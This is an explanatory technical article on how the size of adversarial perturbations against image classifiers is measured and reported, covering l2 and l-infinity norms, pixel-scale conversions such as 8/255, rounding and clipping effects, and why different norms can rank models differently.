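# How the size of adversarial perturbations is measured and reported

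## Adversarial examples and the norms that measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The usual target is an image classifier, a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. It labels the original correctly and gives the altered copy a different label, although a person may see no difference between them. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces the wider field back to at least 2005. It credits the surge of interest to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which included pairs of images that looked alike to people but received different labels from neural networks.

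A classifier is fragile if a tiny alteration to its input can change the label it assigns, and it is more robust the larger the alteration has to be. Comparing classifiers this way requires measuring the size of an alteration, and researchers use several measures.

### Images and perturbations as lists of numbers

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, written x. A grey image has one number per pixel, for its brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

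Three collections of images dominate the literature. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in grey, so d is 784. CIFAR-10, made by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, consists of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, with one byte per pixel for each of three colours, so d is 3,072. ImageNet photographs vary in size, but classifiers commonly take them in at 224 by 224 pixels, also in three colours, so d is 150,528.

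The perturbation, δ, is the altered image minus the original, value by value. Like each image, it is a list of d numbers, most of them small, some positive and some negative. A norm turns that list into one number.

### The l2 and l-infinity norms

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root.

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The l-infinity norm is the largest change made to any single value, ignoring its sign.

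‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|)

Both belong to one family, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with p = 2 for the first and p growing without limit for the second. Two other members turn up less often: the l1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the l0 "norm" counts how many values changed at all. (For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel with three altered colours counts once.)

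The choice of norm can determine which of two perturbations counts as larger. For example, in an image with four values, one perturbation might change a single value by 0.04, while another changes all four by 0.03.

| Measure | One value changed by 0.04 | All four changed by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| l2 norm | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| l-infinity norm | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| l1 norm | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| l0 | 1 | 4 |
| RMS change | 0.02 | 0.03 |

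The first perturbation is smaller than the second in the l2 norm but larger in the l-infinity norm. Both comparisons are correct, so "the smaller perturbation" is meaningful only when the norm is specified.

The last row of the table gives the RMS (root-mean-square) change, which is the l2 norm divided by √d and measures the typical change per value. It is easy to confuse with the l2 norm itself. Carlini and Wagner describe l2 distance in passing as "root-mean-square", though their formula contains no division. Confusing the two gives an error of a factor of √d, which is 2 with four values, 28 on MNIST, about 55 on CIFAR-10 and about 388 on ImageNet.

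### Minimal distance

With a norm in hand, "how small an alteration is enough?" becomes a minimisation problem. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state it in what is now the standard form. Given an image x with true label y, find the δ that makes ‖δ‖ as small as possible, subject to two conditions:

- the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y;
- every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

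The norm of that δ is the minimal distance of the image. Each image has its own, and each norm gives a different one.

For example, suppose a classifier labels a four-value image "light" if the values sum to at least 2, and "dark" otherwise. The image (0.47, 0.47, 0.47, 0.47) sums to 1.88, so it is dark, and adding 0.12 to the sum would make it light. The smallest change that does this, in either the l2 or l-infinity norm, raises each value by 0.03. The minimal distance is therefore 0.06 in l2 and 0.03 in l-infinity.

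The second condition can change the minimal distance. The image (1, 0.88, 0, 0) also sums to 1.88, but its first value is already at the maximum, so the other three have to rise by 0.04 each. The minimal distance increases to 0.04 in l-infinity and about 0.069 in l2. A search that ignored the valid range would return 0.03 and 0.06, for an invalid image whose first value is 1.03.

A simple example shows why researchers measure distance as well as accuracy. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, imagined small square images, each with one vertical or one horizontal line. They added a small constant a to every pixel value in the vertical-line images and subtracted it from every pixel value in the horizontal-line images. A classifier that only sums the pixel values then labels every image correctly while ignoring the line's direction.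 A perturbation with an l2 norm of √d × a, where d is the number of pixels, is enough to flip any of its answers. For 5-by-5 images and a = 0.01, that norm is 0.05, and a smaller a would bring it arbitrarily close to zero while accuracy stayed at 100%.

Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions of an error in use, which compare the classifier's answer on the altered image with its answer on the original, with the true label of the original, or with the true label of the altered image. The last two are equivalent when the change is too small to alter what the image shows. The first differs from them on images that the classifier already got wrong before any change. Those images have a minimal distance of zero if an error means a wrong answer, but a positive distance if it means a changed answer, as it did for Fawzi and colleagues, which makes the average over a test set higher. For a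 classifier that is right 80% of the time, this difference affects a fifth of the entries in the average.

### The first measurements, and why they are upper limits

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the perturbation with the smallest l2 norm that produces a chosen wrong label and keeps every value between 0 and 1. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) incorrectly describes the same search as minimising the l-infinity norm. Szegedy and colleagues reported the RMS change, however, rather than the l2 norm. Averages for their MNIST networks ranged from 0.058 to 0.14, and the figure for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, was 0.0065.

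Multiplying by √d converts these back to l2 norms of about 1.6 to 3.9 on MNIST and about 2.5 on ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels. The ImageNet perturbations are no smaller than the MNIST ones in l2, but they are roughly 9 to 22 times smaller per value because they are spread over 192 times as many values. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) repeated the experiment and found average distortions of 0.089 for a small MNIST network and 0.0107 for VGG16, another ImageNet classifier, so the pattern holds with different networks and newer software.

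All of these figures are distances that a search found, so they are upper limits on the minimal distance. If an attack finds a misclassified image at distance 0.12, the nearest one cannot be farther away than that and may well be closer. Someone attacking the toy classifier above could raise a single value of the first image by 0.12, succeed, and report 0.12 in both norms, although the minimal distances are 0.06 and 0.03. A lower limit requires a proof that no misclassified image exists within some distance, and Carlini and Wagner note that such proofs are much harder to obtain than attacks.

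For very small networks, researchers can measure how far the upper limit given by an attack is above the true minimum distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, trained an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits. They then used Reluplex, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance or finds one, to narrow down the minimum distance step by step. Under the l-infinity norm, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. In those 38, the attack's average distance was 0.042, and the average true minimum was 0.038.

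On average, the attack performed well, finding distances close to the true minimum. But in many individual cases the true distance was 30% or 40% lower, because the attack had settled on the nearest misclassified input in the direction it first took and missed a closer one elsewhere. Finding the exact minimum is also an NP-complete problem, so in practice the computation required can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. In 2017 the exact method could handle networks of a few hundred nodes. For larger networks, a reported minimal distance was normally the smallest that some attack had found.

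### A fixed bound instead of a distance

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) switched to the l-infinity norm and justified it by how computers store images. An ordinary digital image keeps 8 bits per colour value and discards any difference finer than 1/255 of the range. They argued that a sensible classifier should not change its answer when the change to each value is too small for the file to record. This condition limits the largest change to any value, which is what the l-infinity norm measures.

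They also argued that a perturbation's effect can grow with the number of values, d. In a classifier that weights each value and sums the results, moving every value by ε in the unfavourable direction shifts the sum by ε times d times the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with d, while the l-infinity norm stays at ε. For the toy classifier, whose weights are all 1, a change of 0.03 per value moves the sum by 0.12 when there are four values and by 23.5 when there are 784.

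Goodfellow and colleagues fixed ε in advance, altered every test image by that much in one fast step, and counted the errors. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a simple one-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong and a deeper network 89.4%. If all 784 values change by 0.25, the l2 norm is 7.0, well above the 1.6 to 3.9 of the earlier experiments. The two sets of results do not conflict, because the earlier norms are distances at which a search first found an error, while the error rates are the shares of images misclassified at a distance chosen beforehand.

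Current work still uses two measures of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives both as common definitions: the worst that can happen within a perturbation size ε, and the average or median minimal distance to an adversarial example. The first corresponds to fixed-threshold attacks, which look for any error within ε, and the second to minimum-norm attacks, which look for the closest error they can find.

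Average minimal distance and error rate at a fixed ε can rank models differently. Suppose one model has minimal distances of 0.01 and 0.09 on two images, and another has 0.04 on both. The first has the better average, 0.05 against 0.04, but at ε = 0.03 it fails on one image while the second fails on neither. For this reason, Bastani and colleagues proposed reporting both adversarial frequency, the share of images with an error within ε, and adversarial severity, the average minimal distance among those images alone. A model that rarely fails within ε, but does so under very small perturbations, scores well on frequency and badly on severity.

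### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

The usual measure for a fixed threshold ε, which many papers call the "budget", is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation up to ε. Equivalently, robust accuracy is the share of images whose minimal distance is greater than ε. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly.

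Attacks can only overestimate minimal distance, so they can only overestimate robust accuracy too. An image that survives an attack may still have an error within ε that the attack missed. The 89.4% error rate above therefore means that robust accuracy is at most 10.6%, and a more thorough search could lower that bound.

Attack success rate describes the same outcome from the attacker's side, but papers differ over what to divide by. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides by the number of images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack (for attacks that accept any wrong label). *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides by the number of all images and counts every one that ends up mislabelled. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 450 of those, robust accuracy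 is 45%, and the success rate is 450/900 = 50% by the first formula and (450 + 100)/1,000 = 55% by the second.

The gap between the success rate over all images and the rate over correctly labelled images widens as clean accuracy falls. Two of the defended CIFAR-10 models that Dong and colleagues tested had clean accuracies of 87.3% and 66.3%. If an attack left both with 40% robust accuracy, its success rate over all images would be 60% for each. Over correctly labelled images, it would be 54% for the first model and 40% for the second, so the less accurate model would look much harder to attack.

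Differences of this size matter when the effects under study are small. *SDM* (2026), which introduces an attack of that name, reports success rates at six thresholds in each norm, from 4/255 to 24/255 in l-infinity and from 0.5 to 3.0 in l2. It reports that the attack leads two established attacks by between 0.49% and 1.37%. The comparison is fair within one paper because every attack shares a denominator. A lead that small could vanish or change sign when compared with a figure from another paper that uses a different denominator.

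## Pixel units: what 8/255 means and how to convert it

Papers usually write an l-infinity threshold as a fraction such as 8/255. The denominator is 255 because an 8-bit colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which gives 255 equal steps between none of a colour and all of it. Each step is called a grey level, even for red, green and blue values. At a threshold of 8/255, an attack may raise or lower every value by up to eight grey levels, so a value of 100 could become anything from 92 to 108. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, trace the usual CIFAR-10 thresholds of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to these 8-bit colour channels.

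Neural networks rarely work directly on the whole-number pixel values stored in an image. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, describe an image classifier as a normaliser, which converts the whole numbers to decimals, followed by a network, which assigns the label. Most attacks alter the decimals. Normalisers differ between networks, so the same change to a picture can appear as different numbers, and the size of a change is ambiguous unless its scale is given.

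### One threshold on four scales

Pixel values are commonly stored on scales from 0 to 1, from 0 to 255 or from −1 to 1. Many networks use a fourth scale, which subtracts each colour's average over the training images and divides by that colour's standard deviation. The subtraction cancels out when an altered image is compared with its original, so only the division changes the perturbation's size. For red in ImageNet photographs, the usual standard deviation is 0.229 on the 0-to-1 scale.

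| Scale | One grey level | 4/255 becomes | 8/255 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.0039 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 |
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0078 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 |
| Standardised, deviation 0.229 | 0.0171 | 0.0685 | 0.1370 |

The number 0.0314 appears twice in the table, once for eight grey levels and once for four. If a paper gives a threshold of 0.0314 without naming the scale, readers can't tell which of the two it means. Standardised values cause a smaller problem, because the standard deviations for green and blue, 0.224 and 0.225, are slightly smaller than red's. A change of 4/255 becomes 0.0685 in red, 0.0700 in green and 0.0697 in blue, so a single limit on the standardised values would allow slightly more change in red than in green or blue.

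Mistakes in this conversion usually make a model look better than it is. Suppose a researcher intends to test at 8/255 but applies 0.0314 directly to inputs that run from −1 to 1. The attack can then change each pixel value by only four grey levels, or by about 1.8 if the inputs are standardised ImageNet images. For one CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples, Risse and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 8% at 8/255 and 32% at 4/255. Testing that network at four grey levels by mistake would therefore quadruple its score, and 32% would look like an ordinary result. The opposite mistake, entering 8 where inputs run from 0 to 1, is easier to notice because the attack can replace the whole picture and accuracy collapses.

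Treating the normaliser as part of the model is safest, because every attack then starts from the same scale. *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020), a standard set of four attacks run at one fixed threshold, requires models that accept values from 0 to 1.

### When 8/255 became 0.031

As a decimal, 8/255 is 0.03137. Several papers on defended models used 0.031, which is 7.9 grey levels rather than 8. Croce and Hein tested each model at the threshold from its original paper and put a star beside the models tested at 0.031.

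RobustBench, a public leaderboard that took over these evaluations, still marks the difference. In April 2026, seven of the 99 entries in its CIFAR-10 table for l-infinity had a note that they used "0.031 ≈ 7.9/255 instead of 8/255". So did three of the 38 entries in its table for CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

The effect can be roughly estimated from figures by Risse and colleagues. Between 4/255 and 8/255, their four defended CIFAR-10 models lost 4 to 6 percentage points of robust accuracy per grey level. At that rate, the missing tenth of a grey level would be worth about half a point. Those networks were small, and the large ones on the leaderboard may lose accuracy at a different rate, but half a point is enough to change the order of some neighbouring models. The marked model in 35th place had a robust accuracy of 59.64%, and the unmarked model behind it had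 59.53%.

The discrepancy would be larger if attacks had to produce ordinary 8-bit images, because pixel values could then change only by whole grey levels. A limit of 7.9 would allow a change of at most seven levels, while 8/255 would allow eight. At the same rates, that full grey level would make a difference of 4 to 6 points. RobustBench's evaluations allow fractional changes, so its marked entries have only the smaller advantage.

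### From l2 norms to grey levels

An l2 norm also changes with the scale. A norm of 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 is 127.5 on the scale from 0 to 255 and 1.0 on the scale from −1 to 1. No single factor converts it to a standardised scale, because standardising divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, so the norm has to be recalculated from the perturbation itself.

Even on a known scale, an l2 norm is hard to picture. The RMS change is easier to picture once it is in grey levels:

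RMS change in grey levels = 255 × ‖δ‖₂ / √d

The table below applies this to two common thresholds and to three distances from *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), which searched for the smallest perturbations that fool each of six models. All norms are on the scale from 0 to 1, and the ImageNet rows assume images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Case | l2 norm | √d | RMS change, grey levels |
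|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, common threshold | 0.5 | 55.4 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, common threshold | 3.0 | 388 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, median distance, defended model | 1.15 | 28 | 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10, median distance, defended model | 0.72 | 55.4 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, median distance, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.13 | 388 | 0.085 |

The ImageNet threshold is six times the CIFAR-10 threshold in l2 norm, but the typical change per value is slightly smaller. The MNIST distance of 1.15 is well under half the ImageNet threshold, but it corresponds to a typical change per value five times as large.

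However, an RMS change gives only a lower limit on the l-infinity norm. An RMS change of 2.3 grey levels on a CIFAR-10 image could come from all 3,072 values moving by 2.3, or from a single value moving by 127.5.

### Larger images have larger l2 norms

The conversion also requires the network's input size. Some ImageNet classifiers take 299 by 299 pixel images instead of 224 by 224. At the larger size, an l2 norm of 3.0 corresponds to an RMS change of 1.5 grey levels rather than 2.0.

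Enlarging a picture by repeating its pixels shows how image size alone affects the l2 norm. If each pixel of a 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 picture becomes a 7 by 7 block of identical pixels, the picture grows to 224 by 224. When an altered copy is enlarged the same way, each change appears 49 times. The sum of squared changes grows 49-fold and the l2 norm sevenfold, so an l2 perturbation of 0.5 becomes one of 3.5, above the common ImageNet threshold. The l-infinity norm and the RMS change stay the same, and the two pictures look as similar as before.

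Whether a model's minimal distance grows in the same way depends on how the model uses the extra pixels. If it first shrinks the picture back by averaging each block, the smallest l2 change that shifts an average by a given amount moves all 49 pixels equally, so the minimal l2 distance is seven times as large. If it keeps only one pixel from each block, an attacker needs to alter only that pixel, so the minimal l2 distance stays the same and the RMS change falls to a seventh. RMS change therefore makes images of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't remove every effect of size.

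For a similar reason, Carlini and Wagner warned against comparing models directly, and they used counts of altered pixels as an example. Their attack had to change about 10 times as many pixels to switch an ImageNet label as to switch an MNIST label. But their ImageNet pictures had 114 times as many pixels, so the altered share was less than a tenth as large.

### Mean squares and relative sizes

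Some papers report the mean squared change, which is the square of the RMS change, so halving a perturbation divides the mean squared change by four. Converting from a 0-to-1 scale to a 0-to-255 scale multiplies a norm by 255 but a mean square by 255², or 65,025.

Brendel and colleagues give two confusingly different l2 distances for the undefended ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. Their results table lists a median distance of 0.13, while their description of the model quotes an earlier measurement in which accuracy fell to 50% for "L2 perturbations" of up to 1 × 10⁻⁷. Both figures describe the distance at which half the images are misclassified, but they differ by a factor of more than a million.

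Squaring the l2 norm of 0.13 and dividing by 150,528 values gives a mean square of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. The earlier figure of 1 × 10⁻⁷ is almost certainly a mean square mislabeled as an l2 norm, and the two measurements agree.

Other rows of the same table use different, unstated units. For the defended MNIST model, the smallest number of altered values is listed as 0.07143, which is 56/784, a share rather than a count. The l1 distance is listed as 0.00377. This would make no sense as an l1 norm beside an l2 distance of 1.15, because a perturbation's l1 norm is never smaller than its l2 norm. It is plausible as an average change per value, and multiplying it by 784 gives an l1 norm of about 3.0. Simple inequalities like this are often enough to identify a missing unit.

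Another convention comes from DeepFool, an attack introduced in 2016 by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, who divided the l2 norm of each perturbation by the l2 norm of the image and averaged the ratio over the test set. The ratio is the same on the scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 255, and repeating pixels does not affect it, but it depends on brightness. Two uniformly grey ImageNet pictures, one with every value at 0.5 and the other at 0.25, have norms of 194 and 97, so a perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.13 has a relative size of 0.0007 on the first and 0.0013 on the second. On the scale from −1 to 1, where mid-grey is zero, the first picture would have a norm of zero and the ratio would be undefined. Converting a relative size back to an l2 norm requires the norms of the images and the scale used to measure them.

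### Saving a perturbation as an 8-bit file

In grey levels, the distances for the undefended ResNet-50 are well below one. The median l2 distance of 0.13 is an RMS change of 0.085 grey levels. Under the l-infinity norm, Brendel and colleagues' attack reduced the network's accuracy to 37% with changes of at most 0.0006, or 0.15 grey levels, which is too small for an 8-bit file to record.

If the original picture consists of whole grey levels and the software rounds to the nearest one, any change smaller than half a level disappears. A file saved with the l-infinity perturbations at 0.0006 would therefore be identical to the original. The smallest l-infinity change that an 8-bit file can hold is one grey level, or 0.0039, which is 6.5 times 0.0006.

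An l2 perturbation is uneven, so a few of its larger entries might survive rounding, but the norm limits how many. On the 0-to-255 scale, an l2 norm of 0.13 becomes 33, and the squared changes add up to about 1,100. A change must be at least half a level to survive, so each surviving value adds at least 0.25 to that sum. At most about 4,400 of the 150,528 values can survive, or 2.9%, and only if the perturbation changes no others. If the changes instead followed a bell curve with the same RMS, half a level would be almost six standard deviations out, and probably none would survive.

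Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, calculated how rounding changes the l2 norm on average, modelling the perturbation as pointing in a random direction. When the changes are large compared with a grey level, rounding adds an error spread evenly between −½ and +½, whose mean square is 1/12. The expected squared norm therefore grows from ρ² to ρ² + d/12, where ρ is the norm before rounding and d is the number of values in the image. When the changes are small, most of them round to zero and the norm shrinks. For 299-by-299 images, rounding switches from shrinking the norm to increasing it at an RMS change of about 0.28 grey levels, which is far above the ResNet-50 median.

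The fast one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the same ε, so rounding affects every change in the same way. It cancels the attack completely when ε is below half a grey level, and enlarges every change to a full level when ε is between half a level and one level.

Bonnet and colleagues saved perturbed photographs as PNG files, which store whole numbers exactly. All four examples against an undefended ResNet-50 went back to their correct labels, although the files still differed from the originals by an RMS change of 0.23 to 0.33 grey levels. Against a defended ResNet-50 the perturbations were much larger, from 7 to 12 grey levels. Rounding could not have erased changes that large, but it still undid three of the four. A likely reason for these three failures is that an attack looking for the smallest perturbation stops just past the point where the label changes,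 so a small disturbance in the wrong direction is enough to bring the correct label back.

Bu and colleagues ran 20 open-source attack tools and compared their success rates before and after converting the tools' outputs to whole numbers. The success rate fell for 14 tools, by more than 50% for eight of them and by more than 70% for six. In the worst cases it fell from 100% to 10%.

Carlini and Wagner had earlier reported that rounding would only "slightly degrade" their results, and the size of their perturbations helps to explain the difference. Bu and colleagues point out that this remark was based on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's average l2 distance on that dataset was 1.76, an RMS change of 16 grey levels, so a rounding error of at most half a level was small by comparison. On CIFAR-10 the average was 0.33, or 1.5 grey levels. They also counted successes only after rounding. When rounding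 made an attack fail, they adjusted one pixel value at a time until the image fooled the network again, which always worked.

### Better rounding

A perturbation that fails after ordinary rounding may succeed if the rounding is chosen more carefully. Bonnet and colleagues let each value round either up or down to a whole number, so a change of 0.15 can become 0 or 1. They use the network's gradient, which estimates how each value affects the answer, to rank the choices by how much they help the attack per unit of added distortion. A binary search then finds the set of choices with the least distortion that still produces a wrong label. On ImageNet, the search needs at most 18 runs of the network per image.

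All four photographs kept their wrong labels with this method. The RMS changes against the undefended network were between 0.32 and 0.51 grey levels, which is equivalent to altering between 10% and 26% of the values by exactly one level each. Across the full test set, even the fast one-step attack fooled the undefended ResNet-50 more than 90% of the time with an RMS change of at most 0.5.

These figures are several times the median of 0.085 that Brendel and colleagues found without rounding. The comparison is loose because the images and attacks differ, but it suggests that an undefended network remains very fragile when attackers are limited to real image files. Carlini and Wagner found the same fragility under l-infinity. On ImageNet, they could obtain any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each value, a change of one grey level.

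The same three researchers later returned to the problem in *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains*. *DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient to choose the direction of rounding, and it distinguishes rounding to the nearest whole number from truncation, which drops everything after the decimal point. Truncation removes any increase smaller than one grey level but enlarges any such decrease to a full level, so a pixel changed from 100 to 100.15 returns to 100, while one changed from 100 to 99.85 becomes 99. Saving the same perturbation with different software can therefore produce different images, and possibly different success rates.

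Rounding can also serve as a defence. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) rounds inputs before classifying them, which removes any l-infinity perturbation smaller than half a step. For inputs that can only be 0 or 1, half a step is 0.5, and accuracy stayed exactly at its clean level for every threshold tested up to 0.3. For 8-bit images, rounding is guaranteed to remove only perturbations smaller than half a grey level, which is a sixteenth of 8/255. That would cover the ResNet-50 perturbations of 0.0006.

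Researchers disagree about whether attacks should have to produce valid image files. The organisers of a 2017 competition on attacks and defences let attackers feed arbitrary decimals to a model. Bonnet and colleagues object that a real attacker has to upload a picture, and that someone who could inject any decimal would have no reason to stay between 0 and 1. They add that a defender could block most published attacks by checking whether the input consists of whole grey levels.

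Their objection is strong for practical attacks but weaker when the aim is to study the model. A minimal distance of 0.085 grey levels still shows how close a typical image is to being misclassified, and it distinguishes between models that a one-level test would rate the same. The undefended ResNet-50 also fails Goodfellow and colleagues' standard that a model should ignore differences too fine for the file to record. A reported distance below half a grey level is therefore informative about the network, but nobody could save and send a perturbation that small.

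### Clipping to the valid range

Two corrections, rounding and clipping, turn an attack's output into an image. Clipping resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. It makes the perturbation smaller or leaves it unchanged, because the original value is already inside that range.

The reduction can be substantial on MNIST, where most of each picture is pure black. Suppose 600 of the 784 pixels are black and a one-step attack moves every pixel by 0.25, pushing half of the black ones downwards. Those 300 pixels cannot go below zero, so clipping cancels their changes. Only the other 484 pixels change, which makes the l2 norm 5.5 instead of 7.0. The l-infinity norm is still 0.25. Measuring before clipping would therefore overstate only the l2 norm, by 27%.

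When Bonnet and colleagues' one-step attack applied a step of one grey level to every value, the measured RMS change was slightly below 1 for some images because some values were already at 0 or 255.

The way an attack handles the limits also affects the distance it finds. Carlini and Wagner compared three methods on MNIST, each with the same objective:

- resetting out-of-range values after every step gave an average l2 distance of 3.41;
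- rewriting the image in terms of a variable that can never leave the range gave 3.47;
- letting the search leave the range, while showing the network a clipped copy, gave 4.11.

All three succeeded every time, so the success rates alone would have hidden a difference of 20% in distance.

Clipping and rounding can each change the size of a perturbation or undo the attack, so success and distance should both be measured on the final image, after clipping and, if the claim concerns real files, after rounding. Rounding can also push a perturbation past a fixed limit if that limit is not a whole number of grey levels. For example, a limit of 0.031 allows a change of 7.9 grey levels, which becomes 8 in the saved file and exceeds the limit. A limit of 8/255 is exactly 8 levels, so if the original image is in whole grey levels, rounding to the nearest level cannot push a change past it.

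## Why the l2 and l-infinity norms can rank models differently

The ranking of two models can change with the norm, even when both are tested on the same images, on the same scale and with the same attack. This is because the two norms allow different perturbations, and models differ in which perturbations they tolerate.

### No fixed factor converts one norm into the other

For a perturbation of d values, the two sizes always satisfy

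‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞

The left-hand inequality holds because the sum of squared changes includes the square of the largest change, and the right-hand one holds because none of the sum's d terms exceeds that square. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, point out that both limits can be reached. The two norms are equal when only one value changes, and the l2 norm is √d times as large when all values change by the same amount.

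On CIFAR-10, where √d is about 55.4, an l-infinity threshold of 8/255 allows perturbations with l2 norms of up to 1.74, more than three times the common l2 threshold of 0.5. But an l2 threshold of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times as much as 8/255. Each test therefore includes perturbations that the other excludes. Croce and Hein (2021) write in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single lp-Threat Models* that researchers choose thresholds so that no norm's set of allowed perturbations contains another's. With an l-infinity threshold of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this requires an l2 threshold between 0.031 and 1.74.

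The same inequality applies to minimal distances. If an image's l-infinity distance is 8/255, its l2 distance could be anything from 0.031 to 1.74. If its l2 distance is 0.5, its l-infinity distance could be anything from 0.009 (2.3 grey levels) to 0.5.

Göpfert and colleagues note that a model robust at some ε in l-infinity is also robust at the same ε in every other lp norm. This guarantee is rarely useful for images. To guarantee robustness at an l2 threshold of 0.5 this way, a model would have to withstand l-infinity perturbations of 0.5, which are large enough to turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

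### The distance to a flat boundary

Linear classifiers show why the two norms can rank models differently. A linear classifier computes a score s = w·x + b for an input x, where w is a list of d weights and b is a constant, and chooses between two labels by the sign of s. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so the input reaches the boundary between the labels when w·δ = −s, and any further step in the same direction changes the label.

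Under the l-infinity norm, the most damaging perturbation is the one from Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, which moves every value by ε in the unfavourable direction. It shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under the l2 norm, the most damaging perturbation is parallel to w and shifts the score by ‖δ‖₂ × ‖w‖₂. Setting each shift equal to |s| gives the distances:

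- l2 distance: |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, reached by changing value i by −s × wᵢ / ‖w‖₂²;
- l-infinity distance: |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁, reached by changing value i by −s × sign(wᵢ) / ‖w‖₁.

Both are cases of Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖_p × ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the l_q norm is the dual of the l_p norm. The l2 norm is its own dual. The l1 and l-infinity norms are duals of each other, so the l1 distance is |s| divided by the largest absolute weight.

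Risse and colleagues prove the general formula and show that the best perturbation changes each value in proportion to |wᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). For l2, this power is 1, so values with larger weights change more. For l-infinity, it is 0, so every value with a non-zero weight changes equally. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit and the change concentrates on the value with the largest weight.

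The earlier "light" or "dark" classifier is linear, with four weights of 1 and b = −2, and it gives the first image a score of −0.12. Dividing 0.12 by the weights' l2 norm, 2, gives the same l2 distance as before, 0.06, and dividing it by their l1 norm, 4, gives the same l-infinity distance, 0.03. The true distances can be larger because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

### Two linear models that change places

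Suppose two linear models each take 100 input values. Model A has a weight of 1 on one value and 0 on the rest, while model B has a weight of 0.1 on all 100. For the same image, A's score is 0.2 and B's is 0.3.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| l2 norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| l1 norm of the weights | 1 | 10 |
| l2 distance | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| l-infinity distance | 0.2 | 0.03 |

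B is more robust in l2, and A is more robust in l-infinity. An attack with an l2 threshold of 0.25 can fool A but not B, while an attack with an l-infinity threshold of 0.1 can fool B but not A.

Fooling A takes a change of 0.2 to the one value it uses, so the distance is 0.2 in both norms. Fooling B takes a change of 0.03 to each of the 100 values. The l2 norm combines these changes into a distance of 0.3, while the l-infinity norm measures only the largest, which is 0.03. B would need a score of 2.0 to match A's l-infinity distance, and its l2 distance would then be ten times A's.

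The gap widens with the number of values. If B's weights were spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with their l2 norm still 1, their l1 norm would be 55.4. A score of 0.3 would then correspond to an l-infinity distance of 0.0054, or 1.4 grey levels, while the l2 distance would stay at 0.3.

A reader could not work out any of this from the scores alone. Doubling all of a model's weights and its constant doubles every score without moving the boundary, so scores are comparable here only because both sets of weights have an l2 norm of 1.

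### Rescaled curves can still cross

For a linear model, the l2 distance is the l-infinity distance times c = ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂. This factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every image. It is 1 for A and 10 for B.

Risse and colleagues prove this as a theorem about robustness curves, which show the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified at each threshold. For a linear model, the share at an l-infinity threshold of ε equals the share at an l2 threshold of cε, where c does not depend on ε. Changing the norm therefore only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. Images that the model already gets wrong do not affect this result, because they count at every threshold in both norms. Göpfert and colleagues had already proved the result for l1, l2 and l-infinity, and Risse and colleagues extend it to every lp norm.

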